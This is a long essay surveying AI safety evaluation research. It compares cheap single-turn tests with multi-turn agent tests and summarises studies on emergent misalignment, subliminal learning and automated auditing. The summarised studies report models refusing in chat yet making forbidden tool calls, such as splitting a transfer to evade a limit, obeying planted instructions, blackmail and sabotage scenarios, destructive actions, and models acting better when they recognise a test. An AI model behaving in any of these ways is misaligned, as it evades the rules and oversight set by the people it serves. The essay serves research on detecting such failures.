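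Hoelzemann and colleagues advise funders to pay for "floodlights", meaning data that cover a whole field instead of one promising spot. Their main example is the Human Genome Project, which mapped all human genes. In AI safety, this advice could favour cheap experiments. $20,000 buys more than 600,000 short prompts to GPT-6 Astra, enough to test 600 kinds of behaviour a thousand times each. Such a survey would cover far more kinds of behaviour than a single agent study, but only those that show up in one reply.

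## What do single-turn tests miss?

When researchers turn a chat question into an agent study, they usually give the model both tools to act with and many more turns. Only the extra turns are expensive. A model can call a tool in its first reply, so a researcher can test for unsafe tool use at roughly the price of an ordinary prompt.

Several teams have made paired comparisons, giving the same model the same request in two settings. Some vary the tools and others the length.

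### The same request with and without tools

In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,304 prompts in matched sets of three. One prompt in each set makes a request in ordinary chat, one makes it when the model has tools, and one adds pressure to comply. Half the sets contain harmful requests. The prompts cover finance, healthcare, education and law, and the tools can, for example, retrieve a patient's record or change a student's grade. A program checked each tool call for 20 forbidden actions, such as leaving out a required approval.

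The team's main measure, conditioned divergence, looks only at the harmful requests that a model refused in chat:

conditioned divergence = requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools ÷ all requests refused in chat

Qwen3-14B refused 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat. When it had tools, it made an unsafe call on 150 of those 289, so its conditioned divergence was 52 percent. The measure leaves out requests the model didn't refuse in chat, so a model can't get a high score just by refusing little.

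The table gives the results for all five models without added pressure. The last column follows from the paper's other figures.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls on those requests (conditioned divergence) | Unsafe calls on the other harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
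| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

Every model made fewer unsafe calls on the requests it had refused in chat, so the chat test had some predictive value. But for Qwen the difference was only ten points, which made its refusals in chat a very weak predictor of which requests it would act on.

Command R's low score is less reassuring than it looks. It called a tool on only 11 percent of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools on only 40 percent of harmless requests, compared with 83 percent for Llama.

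Gupta and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the comparison. The chat prompts never mention tools, while the other prompts name specific ones, so some of the gap may come from the wording rather than the tools. Replacing neutral standing instructions with a version that had safety reminders lowered conditioned divergence from 25 to 3 percent for Gemma, but only from 63 to 39 percent for Qwen.

The team also looked for a cause inside the models. Earlier research had linked refusal in chat to a single internal signal. This signal was weaker in four of the five models when they had tools, and a weaker signal predicted unsafe calls in all five. But restoring it to its chat level prevented only 13 to 34 percent of unsafe calls in four of the models. In the fifth, Gemma, it prevented 90 percent, but almost entirely because the model stopped calling tools. The weaker signal seems to be only part of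 the explanation.

Li and Zhao (2026) argue in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* that we shouldn't expect chat refusals to carry over to actions. Instructions for making a weapon are harmful whoever asked for them, so a model can learn to recognise and withhold them. But deleting an account is harmful only if the user had no authority to order it, and the model may not be able to tell that from the text it reads. This argument is strongest when nobody has told the model what it is allowed to do. It explains less of the gap Gupta and colleagues found, since their program could spot forbidden actions from the tool calls alone.

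Single-turn tests also don't show what happens when a model breaks a rule it has been given. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B a simple banking policy, which banned transfers of more than $1,000 and splitting a larger payment to get around the limit. It tested the models on 250 requests in three settings: without tools, with tools that let violations go through, and with tools that blocked them.

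In chat, Llama never gave advice that broke the policy. With tools, it broke or tried to break the policy in 63 percent of runs with plain requests and 85 percent of runs with ambiguous ones. In one example, it refused in chat to transfer $2,000, but with tools it made two transfers of $1,000.

The 85 percent is the highest of ten results, one for each combination of model and type of request, and the lowest is zero. In the paper's results, only Llama complied perfectly in chat, although the abstract describes perfect compliance by both models. Mistral gave advice that broke the policy in up to 18 percent of chats, depending on the type of request. For urgent requests, its violation rate was 18 percent both in chat and with tools. The chat and tool rates also measure different things, because a chatbot with no tools can only give bad advice about a transfer, not make one.

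Even so, the study points to something that a standard set of harmful prompts would miss. Its requests were all routine office work, and none was openly harmful.

### Do newer models have the same problem?

The models in both studies are small or old by the standards of late 2026. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six stronger ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and collected 17,420 usable results. All six models sometimes refused a request in words but made the forbidden tool call anyway. Even when the instructions told the model to check that each action was authorised, this happened 219 times, or in about 5 percent of the harmful-request runs with those instructions.

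Anyone who scored only the models' final replies would have counted those 219 runs as safe. But the refusal and the tool call came from the same run, so the study doesn't show how the models would have answered in plain chat.

*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) put coding agents in control of physical devices and recorded no refusals from any model. Runs with GPT-6 Astra, a current model, ended in an unsafe outcome 72 percent of the time at low reasoning effort and 94 percent at high effort. The percentages fit about 35 runs per setting, so the samples may have been small. If the difference is real, a researcher who lowered the reasoning effort to save money would have made the model look safer. These results have no chat baseline, so we can't tell how much of the problem a chat test would have missed.

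### Testing tools is cheap

Gupta and colleagues found the gap between chat and tool use with single-turn experiments. They collected one reply to each prompt from each model and did not execute the tool calls. If each prompt, including its tool descriptions, were 1,500 tokens and each reply 500, running all 2,304 prompts on GPT-6 Astra would cost about $92.

Cartagena and Teixeira are independent researchers, and their runs lasted at most ten turns, so high inference prices are a poor excuse for leaving tools out of a safety test. Writing the mock tools and the rules for scoring them takes more work than writing a list of questions, but that work doesn't use tokens.

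### How much does length add?

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in simulated workplaces, over conversations that averaged 14.7 turns. Another model played the user and often adapted its requests to the agent's replies. In the 16 unsafe runs that the paper graphs, no agent had done anything unsafe by turn 4, so a four-turn test would have missed them all. Half had done something unsafe by turn 11, and the last did so on turn 19.

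The benchmark's overall results are much less dramatic. Asif and colleagues also reported how often each model did something unsafe when they limited the number of turns:

| Turns allowed | Average of 13 models | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-4o | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8% | 0% | 5% | 18% |
| 4 | 11.8% | 1% | 11% | 35% |
| 8 | 17.0% | 1% | 17% | 47% |
| Full length | 22.2% | 2% | 22% | 58% |

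On average, one turn revealed about a quarter of the failures, and four turns revealed about half. If half of all failures happen by turn 4, the chance that 16 randomly chosen failures would all happen later is about 1 in 65,000, so the 16 runs in the graph almost certainly aren't typical of the benchmark.

The one-turn test also ranked the models in the same order as the full test, except where it produced ties. But five models scored 0 or 1 percent on one turn, and their rates in the full test ranged from 2 to 8 percent. With only the short test, researchers could have identified the worst models but learned little about how the best ones differed.

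Extra turns raised the unsafe rate partly because the simulated user could adapt its approach to the agent's replies. When the user couldn't see the agent's previous reply, the average unsafe rate was about 12.5 percent instead of 22.2 percent.

Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, measured the effect of length more directly. They ran 180 scenarios with a limit of four turns and again with a limit of ten, using five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6:

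| Type of risk | Scenarios | Unsafe with 4 turns | Unsafe with 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon instability (errors that build up over many steps) | 35 | 62.9% | 80.0% |
| Objective drift (the agent gradually changes its goal) | 35 | 62.9% | 62.9% |
| The other 14 types | 110 | 30.9% | 35.5% |
| All | 180 | 43.3% | 49.4% |

The overall increase is 11 unsafe scenarios. The paper's significance test (p = 0.035) implies that 17 scenarios went from safe to unsafe and six went the other way. Giving an agent more turns shouldn't undo an earlier unsafe action, so those six are probably due to chance differences between runs. For long-horizon instability, six scenarios changed, all from safe to unsafe. The team had also expected objective drift to get worse with more turns, but it didn't.

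### Why one result looks large and the other modest

The BLINDSPOT graph includes only runs that ended badly and shows when they went wrong. Jia and colleagues counted all runs and measured how many more went wrong with extra turns. Suppose 100 agents work for 20 turns and five of them do something unsafe, all after turn 4. A four-turn test would miss all five failures, and the extra turns would raise the unsafe rate by five percentage points.

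The two benchmarks show similar increases when measured in percentage points. The average rate in BLINDSPOT rose by 5.2 points between four turns and eight, and the rate in ForesightSafety-SAGE rose by 6.1 points between four turns and ten. The relative increases differ more, at 44 percent and 14 percent, because ForesightSafety-SAGE started from a much higher rate.

Scenario design also affects when failures happen. Only three of BLINDSPOT's 22 attack families can take place in a single step. Many of the others start with harmless requests, so late failures are partly built into the test. The simulated user in ForesightSafety-SAGE applies pressure from the start. Jia and colleagues examined 170 unsafe runs and found that the first unsafe step came within two turns in 93 of them.

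Both teams used simulated users designed to cause trouble, so their results show how agents handle a user who keeps pressuring them, but not how often ordinary long tasks go wrong.

Jia and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 to simulate the user and judge the outcomes, and it was one of the five models they tested for the effect of length. When people checked a sample, their labels matched GPT-5.4's 78 percent of the time, while two people judging the same run agreed 80 percent of the time. GPT-5.4's mistakes would largely cancel out in the comparison if it judged short and long runs equally strictly, but stricter judging of long runs would look like an effect of length. The human check covered only four-turn runs, so it can't rule this out.

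### Separating tools from length

Extra turns can matter even when the model has no tools. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that longer chats succeeded more often than single prompts with the same harmful aims. But the prompts and chats came from different methods, so some of the difference may be due to how well each method works.

*APort Vault* (2026) tests whether agents make payments they shouldn't. Multi-turn attacks succeeded more often than single-turn ones, but nearly all of the difference came from one type of attack. At three of the benchmark's difficulty levels, there were 10 forbidden payments in about 36,600 single-turn attempts and 130 in about 34,900 multi-turn attempts, roughly a fourteenfold increase in the rate. That one type accounted for 112 of the 130 payments. Without it, the rate only doubled, based on 9 single-turn and 18 multi-turn payments. The paper warns that a few similar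 attacks can produce a large average effect, and recommends reporting each type of attack separately.

Single-turn tests may be good enough for openly harmful requests. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* compares single exchanges with multi-step runs and presents the results as an indication that single-turn tests of refusal can work, though not as a controlled test of length. The main exception was Llama 3.1 8B, which refused considerably more often in the multi-step runs.

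The evidence suggests that researchers generally need tools, but not many turns, to find out whether a model will carry out a request it would refuse in chat. They need more turns to study errors that build up, permissions that expire partway through a task, and users who change tactics after a refusal. Even so, eight turns were enough to uncover about three-quarters of the failures in BLINDSPOT.

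None of these studies varies tools and length independently. A researcher could do this by giving a model the same 200 requests in four settings, combining chat or tools with one turn or ten. At the illustrative Claude Opus 5 prices with caching, the runs would cost about $120, plus the cost of a simulated user, so price isn't much of an obstacle.

### Measuring ability takes far more tokens

Safety researchers also want to know what a model can do, such as whether it could break into a company's network. Tests run on a small budget can give seriously misleading answers to this kind of question.

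AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated the length of the hacking tasks that the best models could complete 80 percent of the time, measured by the time a skilled person would need. The estimate was about two hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. No model completed The Last Ones, the simulated network attack, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

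The token limit also changed how fast AI seemed to be improving. Newer models made better use of the extra tokens, so the trend over the previous year was about 60 percent steeper at the higher limit. A researcher who could afford only the lower limit would have underestimated both the models' ability and their rate of progress.

These longer runs are not always very expensive. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes an earlier test with the security firm Irregular, in which runs capped at 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and at most $60. About 8 percent of the tasks needed more than 10 million tokens. At that average price, running AISI's set of 71 hacking tasks five times each would cost about $3,550 per model. A MATS fellow with the largest compute budget could pay for this with one week's funds.

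Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount, so further gains quickly become expensive. Going from 25 million tokens to 50 million takes ten times as many extra tokens as going from 2.5 million to 5 million, for roughly the same gain.

Extra tokens don't help on every task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. On software, mathematics and hacking tasks, scores often kept rising well beyond that budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when agents can check their own work, for instance by running code they have written.

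The test rules contributed to these gains. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 answers per attempt on the non-hacking tasks, and in half the runs they told the model whether each answer was right. The hacking tests also told models when they had succeeded. Such feedback is fairly realistic for a hacker, who can see whether a break-in has worked, but much less so for an agent giving legal advice.

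One very long run may not be the best use of the money either. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that agents kept improving as their budgets grew from 100,000 tokens to 100 million, but the gains slowed. Beyond a certain point, starting several sessions helped more than extending one.

### A costlier test can still mislead

A long, expensive agent test may still measure the wrong thing. BLINDSPOT and ForesightSafety-SAGE both test tool-using agents under pressure from a simulated user, but they give opposite results for some models. Llama 3.3 70B was unsafe in 7 percent of BLINDSPOT runs and more than 80 percent of ForesightSafety-SAGE runs. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 41 percent and less than 10 percent.

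Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied this kind of disagreement by running 18 models from 2024 and 2025 on the same three benchmarks. Besides AgentHarm's harmful tasks, they used InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent obeys instructions planted in material it reads, and R-Judge, which shows a model the log of another agent's work and asks whether the agent behaved safely. In this table of four of the models, 1 is the best possible score:

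| Model | AgentHarm | InjecAgent | R-Judge (share of safe logs recognised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| o3-mini | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.42 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Mistral Large | 0.24 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

Llama 3.1 8B ranked first of the 18 on AgentHarm, second to last on InjecAgent and last on R-Judge. Wang and colleagues expected the benchmarks to disagree because they measure different behaviours, and don't think the disagreement makes any of them invalid. They argue that nobody should use one of these scores as a substitute for another, or as a measure of safety in general.

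Llama may also have come first because it is less capable. AgentHarm scores a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model can do well by failing. In *Tool Mediation*, the same model had the lowest task-completion scores of the eight tested. A researcher could therefore pay for thousands of agent runs and measure a model's lack of skill instead of its safety.

A cheap test can be scored just as badly. A model that answered "unsafe" to every log in R-Judge would score 0.69 on the benchmark's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models that produced valid results. The measure gives no direct credit for recognising safe behaviour.

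The audit also shows that results from a small sample of models can be misleading. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found what looked like a strong trade-off between AgentHarm and R-Judge scores, with a correlation of −0.64. With all 18, the correlation was 0.02. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Gupta and colleagues' finding that the gap between chat and tools doesn't depend on model size is based on only five models, so it may not hold in a larger sample either.

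The closest match in the audit was between AgentHarm, an expensive test made up of multi-step tasks, and a cheap chat test of 50 forbidden requests in three versions each. Their scores had a correlation of 0.72 after adjusting for the models' general knowledge. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 0.17 to 0.97, and it covers only models that could complete AgentHarm. Both tests measure whether a model will help with something harmful, and 150 short replies may rank models on this in much the same order as a set of multi-step tasks.

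## How much can cheap experiments find out?

Two of the best-known discoveries in recent AI safety research came from asking models short questions. In both cases the researchers had first fine-tuned the model, meaning they trained it further on a small set of examples.

### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues, most of them outside the leading AI companies, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. When they asked it about other subjects, the model told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly, and argued for eradicating humans, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). Researchers call this emergent misalignment, because narrow training led to broad misbehaviour. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on secure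 code, or on insecure code presented as educational, didn't have this effect.

The test itself costs very little. Betley's team based its main results on eight questions. *Position* (2026), a call for stronger evidence in this kind of research, reused those questions and collected 150 answers to each. At 3 cents per short prompt, those 1,200 answers would cost $36 on GPT-6 Astra, not including fine-tuning.

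The result held up when OpenAI spent much more on studying it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced it in GPT-4o and found that training on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance had an even stronger effect than training on insecure code. They also produced it in a reasoning model, o3-mini, by rewarding wrong answers. Inside GPT-4o they found a pattern of activity, which they called a toxic persona, and could change how badly the model behaved by strengthening or weakening it. Outsiders could not have done that last step because OpenAI doesn't release GPT-4o's parameters.

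Results from small models are less consistent. In 2025, Edward Turner and colleagues produced the effect in a model with half a billion parameters. But *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) repeated the insecure-code experiment on 12 open-weight models and found a consistent effect in only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters. Three others showed it in one of two training runs.

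The training data may explain much of this disagreement, since Turner's team used bad advice instead of code. But someone who tried the original experiment only on an 8-billion-parameter model would probably have found nothing and moved on. Betley's team saved money by using short prompts but needed a large model to make the discovery.

Cheap measurement also caused problems. The original team had chosen its eight questions because they showed interesting behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the misalignment rate was 20 percent on those eight and 6 percent on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance. *Position* found rates of 5 to 6 percent after fine-tuning on harmless data about aesthetic preferences and toilet humour, about the same as another team had reported after fine-tuning on insecure code. So a low rate on this test may be weak evidence of whether the training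 data were malicious.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes another misleading result. A handful of good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but this happened because the good and bad examples differed in length. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths, they could make the same model misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. Wang and colleagues had also reported fast realignment, using 200 harmless examples, though their result may have a different cause.

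Researchers found these problems by using more short questions and better controls, without longer tasks. Domingues and colleagues replaced the eight questions with 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, and applied them to eight models and 13 sets of training data. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misbehaviour misbehaved in very different ways.

Researchers who rely on short questions can underestimate how misaligned a model will be as an agent. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers asked a misaligned GPT-4.1 to describe itself, then trained a fresh copy on the descriptions. The copy was slightly more misaligned overall than the original, but only because it behaved worse in tests where it acted as an agent. Its answers to questions were milder than the original's.

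### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

Alex Cloud and colleagues, a team of outside researchers and Anthropic staff, discovered subliminal learning and published the finding in *Nature* in 2026. The researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love owls and then have it continue lists of numbers. They remove anything that isn't a number and train a second copy of the same model, the student, on the lists. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it names owls more often than a student trained on lists from an ordinary teacher. Misalignment can spread from teacher to student in the same way.

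van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the experiment in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. Each teacher wrote 30,000 lists, and each student trained on 10,000 of them. If a request takes 100 tokens and a list takes 50, the 30,000 lists would cost about $21 at GPT-6 Sol's prices.

The team confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5-7B. A Qwen student trained on lists from a teacher primed to favour Donald Trump named Trump in about 78 percent of its answers to questions about politicians, compared with 0.06 percent for the control. The effect was weaker in Gemma3-4B and almost absent in Ministral 8B. A researcher who had tried only Ministral would have missed it, even though the three models are similar in size and cost.

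Some questions are practical to study only in very small models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) followed subliminal learning through the training of eleven Pythia models with 160 million parameters each, about one four-thousandth the size of DeepSeek-V3.1. Pythia's developers published snapshots from throughout training, so the researchers could see when the effect developed. It grew stronger as the teachers' choice of first number became less varied. The companies that build the leading models don't publish such snapshots, so outsiders could not repeat this study on a leading model, whatever their budget.

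In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), Dang, Xie and Younis, from UCLA, Santa Monica College and Mila, tested whether the effect extends to agents. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama teacher to prefer deleting things and had it write plans for 400 safe tasks. They threw out every plan that mentioned deletion, then trained a student on the rest. In a single-turn test with 100 ambiguous tasks, the student chose a destructive action first 35.5 percent of the time, compared with 1.2 percent for the untrained model.

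They then let the agent act for up to eight turns in a simulated environment. The student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9 percent of runs, compared with 6.4 percent for the untrained model. In TerminalBench, a more realistic test, they checked for a different habit, which was whether the models gave everyone full access to a file. The student did this in 7.7 percent of the relevant tasks, and the untrained model never did.

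The single-turn test found a real danger, but the longer test showed that part of the result was a side effect of training on another model's output. A control student, whose teacher had learned to prefer reversible actions, also became more destructive in the single-turn test. That increase disappeared in the longer test, where agents could look around before acting, but the effect of the teacher that preferred deletion remained.

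The cheap test also needed enough tasks and training runs to give reliable results. An earlier version with 20 tasks showed larger effects and an apparent difference between two pairings of models, but that difference disappeared with 100 tasks. Even with 100 tasks, the rate ranged from 8.8 to 59.8 percent across three student models that differed only in the random choices made during training.

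*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) found a related effect in a larger model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on invented logs of agents misbehaving with tools. In a simulated company, the model's rate of leaking information rose from 4.6 percent to about 24 percent, and removing the harmful actions from the training logs made no meaningful difference. But blackmail stayed below 3 percent, and tests for scheming found none.

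### Do improvements on cheap tests carry over?

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, Anthropic, August 2026) reports a large-scale study of whether training a model to do better on short tests also makes it safer elsewhere.

In the paper, AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 did the research. For each of ten failures, such as deception or flattering the user, a team of five agents looked for a training method that fixed it, sharing results to build on each other's work. The agents tested their methods on models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt got about 30 minutes on one graphics card and was then scored on three to five benchmarks. The paper puts the inference cost at roughly $4 an hour per agent, so five agents working for the maximum of 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the cost of the graphics cards.

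The top-scoring method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and on almost every audit in which another AI questioned the model for one, three or five turns. This is good evidence that cheap scores can guide useful work, but the larger models had at most 14 billion parameters, and five turns is a short conversation. Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only when agents work for days.

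For two failures, the team also audited methods from different positions on the leaderboard. The audit scores run from 1 to 10, and lower is safer:

| Method's position on the benchmarks | Deception | Prompt injection (obeying planted instructions) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods in the middle of the leaderboard made the models much safer in the audits than methods at the bottom did, and about as safe as methods at the top. If this pattern is general, cheap benchmarks can identify poor methods but are much less useful for choosing between good ones. Four methods for each of two failures are too few to establish that the pattern is general.

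Using several benchmarks seems to have been essential. When a team of agents worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71 percent of the gap to a perfect score. On two other chat benchmarks, the method closed 2 percent of the gap on one and made things 12 percent worse on the other. Oddly, it did almost as well on InjecAgent, which uses tools, as on the benchmark the team had worked on. Three more teams, each working on one jailbreak or refusal benchmark, made essentially no progress on average on the benchmarks they hadn't seen.

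Anthropic had the same problem with its own models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a test that puts Claude in a fictional company where it can blackmail someone or sabotage a rival's work. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well. Its rate of misbehaviour on the test fell from 22 to 15 percent, and to about 3 percent when the examples also explained the AI's ethical reasoning. But this kind of training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits.

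A much cheaper set of examples consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice without using tools. Three million tokens of these conversations improved the test score as much as 85 million tokens of near-copies of the test, and the model trained on the conversations did best in the audits.

Training on ordinary chats carried over, while training on more realistic data, in which an agent faced temptation in a workplace, did not. Similarity between the training data and the test therefore seems to have mattered more than whether either was cheap. Chen's agents also never saw test items and had to improve several different scores at once, so it was harder to raise the scores without fixing the underlying problem. For an outside researcher, adding a few more cheap benchmarks from different sources is probably a better use of money than running one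 benchmark on a longer task, at least until the cheap scores no longer distinguish between methods.

### Restarting from the decisive moment

Some failures do need a long history, such as an agent forgetting an instruction it received 40 turns earlier. A researcher can study these without paying for the whole history every time:

1. Run the agent on the full task a modest number of times.
2. Read the logs and find the turn where things went wrong, or could have.
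3. Save the conversation and the state of the files just before that turn.
4. Ask the model for its next step from that point many times over.
5. Change one thing in the saved history, such as deleting a warning, and repeat.

Suppose one run in ten reaches a dangerous moment on turn 40, and the agent then fails 30 percent of the time. At the illustrative Claude Opus 5 prices, 200 full runs cost about $500 and reach the moment about 20 times. Sampling 20 next steps from each of those 20 histories yields about 120 failures and adds only about $30, because the stored history is billed at the cached price. Getting 120 failures from full runs would take about 4,000 runs and cost about $10,000.

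The researcher can then work out the overall failure rate:

failure rate = chance of reaching the moment × chance of failing there

Here it is 10 percent × 30 percent, or 3 percent. Estimating the 10 percent still requires full runs, and 120 failures from 20 histories are less varied than 120 from separate runs.

The method works best for comparing explanations of a known failure. It is much worse at discovering new failures, because someone has to recognise the decisive moment first. A single next step also doesn't show whether the agent would have noticed its mistake and undone it. Letting each continuation run for five more turns would help, but the researcher would then have to restore the files and tools as well as the text.

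If researchers reuse one model's history to test a more careful model, they may be testing it in a situation it would never have got into. The more careful model may also behave differently when it reads a record of careless actions presented as its own. Logs from closed models usually omit the hidden reasoning, so even the original model resumes without some of what led to its earlier choices.

Logs from the expensive studies described earlier could be good starting points for cheap experiments. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent disabled its email program while trying to protect a secret. If the team's records are complete enough, researchers could recreate the situation just before that and test ten other models in it, without repeating the two-week experiment. Chen and colleagues suggest, as future work, a related tool that would turn a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test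 that reliably produces it.

### Having a model run the audit

Most of the work in building an agent study goes into the simulated office, the other characters and the scoring. In automated auditing, models do this work. Anthropic released Petri, a free tool for this, in October 2025. The researcher describes a situation or a suspicion in ordinary language. An auditor model then plays the user, invents the results of any tools called by the model being tested, and adapts to what that model does. Another model scores the transcript. According to Anthropic, testing an idea takes only minutes of hands-on work.

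Petri explores widely, while Bloom, a companion tool, measures one behaviour in depth. The researcher chooses a behaviour, and Bloom generates many scenarios that might bring it out, then reports how often and how severely it occurs. In *Bloom*, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) used the tool to test 16 models for four behaviours. Its scores agreed closely with their own labels, and it reliably told normal models from ones they had deliberately made misaligned.

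These tools save labour but may increase the inference bill. The auditor reads the same growing conversation as the target, which roughly doubles the cost of a run if both models are priced the same, and the judge adds more. A researcher can reduce the cost by using a cheaper auditor. The tools are still worth the extra cost where skilled people are scarcer than tokens, as many organisations say they are.

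Researchers lose realism, however. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured how well Petri's transcripts could pass for real use. The transcripts scored 4.6 percent on average, and giving the auditor real instructions, tool descriptions and code raised the score to 32.8 percent.

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures against such recognition, along with 70 new scenarios. A later add-on, Dish, uses the instructions and scaffold from a model's real deployment. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so outsiders no longer depend on a model developer to maintain Petri.

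Kissane and colleagues found that the extra realism did not significantly change how often models cheated on coding tasks. Perhaps being in a test didn't affect those models' behaviour, or even the improved audits were still too easy to recognise as tests. Simulated tools can also fail only in ways the auditor generates, so Petri is a poor way to discover that an agent mishandles a real email server.

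### Fewer tasks, and cheaper ones first

Researchers can also save money by running fewer test questions, which works well on static benchmarks. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that one team cut HELM's computing bill by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept almost the same ranking of models. It also describes tinyBenchmarks, which replaced the 14,000 questions of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, with 100 and predicted the full score to within about 2 percent. Most questions add little information because nearly all models get them right or nearly all get them wrong.

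Agent benchmarks shrink much less. The best method in the article keeps only tasks that agents have passed between 30 and 70 percent of the time, which cuts costs by a factor of 2 to 3.5. If a fraction p of attempts succeed, the variance of the results is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when half succeed and only 0.05 when 95 percent do, so mid-difficulty tasks do the most to distinguish agents. But each remaining task still requires a full rollout, and its result still varies randomly.

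Applied to the earlier studies on GPT-6 Astra, the savings look like this:

| Study | Full cost | Reduction | Reduced cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 short prompts | $120 | 100 to 200 times | $0.60 to $1.20 |
| 4,000 runs of 50 turns | $20,000 | 2 to 3.5 times | $5,700 to $10,000 |

Compression therefore widens the ratio between the two designs from about 170 to several thousand. But it helps the agent study far more in dollars, since nobody had to give up a single-turn experiment because they lacked $119.

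Both methods preserve rankings, but safety researchers often want other information, such as how often an agent makes a rare, serious mistake. An agent that deletes a customer's files once in 100 runs passes that task 99 percent of the time, so a filter that keeps only tasks of medium difficulty would remove it. The filter also requires past results, which a new benchmark doesn't have. It is suited to comparing agents' capabilities or how often they make common mistakes.

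Screening is more flexible. Flash-HELM runs every model on a small sample first, then spends the rest of the budget on the top candidates. A safety researcher could screen scenarios the same way. Running 200 long scenarios once each on Claude Haiku 5.5 costs about $12, compared with $1,000 on GPT-6 Astra. If Haiku does something worrying in 20 of them, running those 20 on Astra costs another $100.

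The stronger model may fail where the weaker one didn't, as happened with emergent misalignment. To check, the researcher should also run Astra on 20 scenarios picked at random from the 180 rejected ones, which would cost another $100. If Astra fails none of them, its true failure rate across all 180 is probably below 14 percent, a loose limit but one the researcher wouldn't have without the check.

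Chen and colleagues propose training models to predict which expensive experiments are worth running. They also propose finding out which short tests predict long-run results. The one-turn results from BLINDSPOT, the simulated-workplace benchmark, suggest that short tests could work for ranking models that fail often, but not for ranking the safest ones.

### Sharing logs

When a team publishes only a final score, everyone else has to pay for the same runs again. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* says that companies, academics and auditors often test the same models on the same benchmarks, but that others can use almost none of the individual results. Every Eval Ever, a project of the EvalEval Coalition, tries to fix this with a common format for results, software that converts logs from popular testing tools into that format, and a public collection of results from dozens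 of contributors.

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard examined its logs and found that agents had broken explicit instructions in their final answer on more than 60 percent of the tasks they failed. Problems with the test environment affected about 40 percent of runs on two benchmarks. The accuracy scores showed neither problem, but anyone with the logs could have found both by paying only for a model to read them.

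The article argues that using each expensive result twice would save more than every compression technique combined. That seems too strong for agent benchmarks, because a second use halves the cost per use and the mid-difficulty filter already saves at least that much. But the two savings multiply, so if two teams share the logs from a filtered study, each could pay between a quarter and a seventh of the original price. Shared logs also provide the past pass rates that the filter needs and the histories needed to restart runs.

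Publishing logs may spoil the test, because the tasks can end up in the training data of later models. Anthropic gives this as one reason evaluations go out of date. A team could reduce the risk by sharing some logs only with researchers who ask for them.

### Waiting for lower prices

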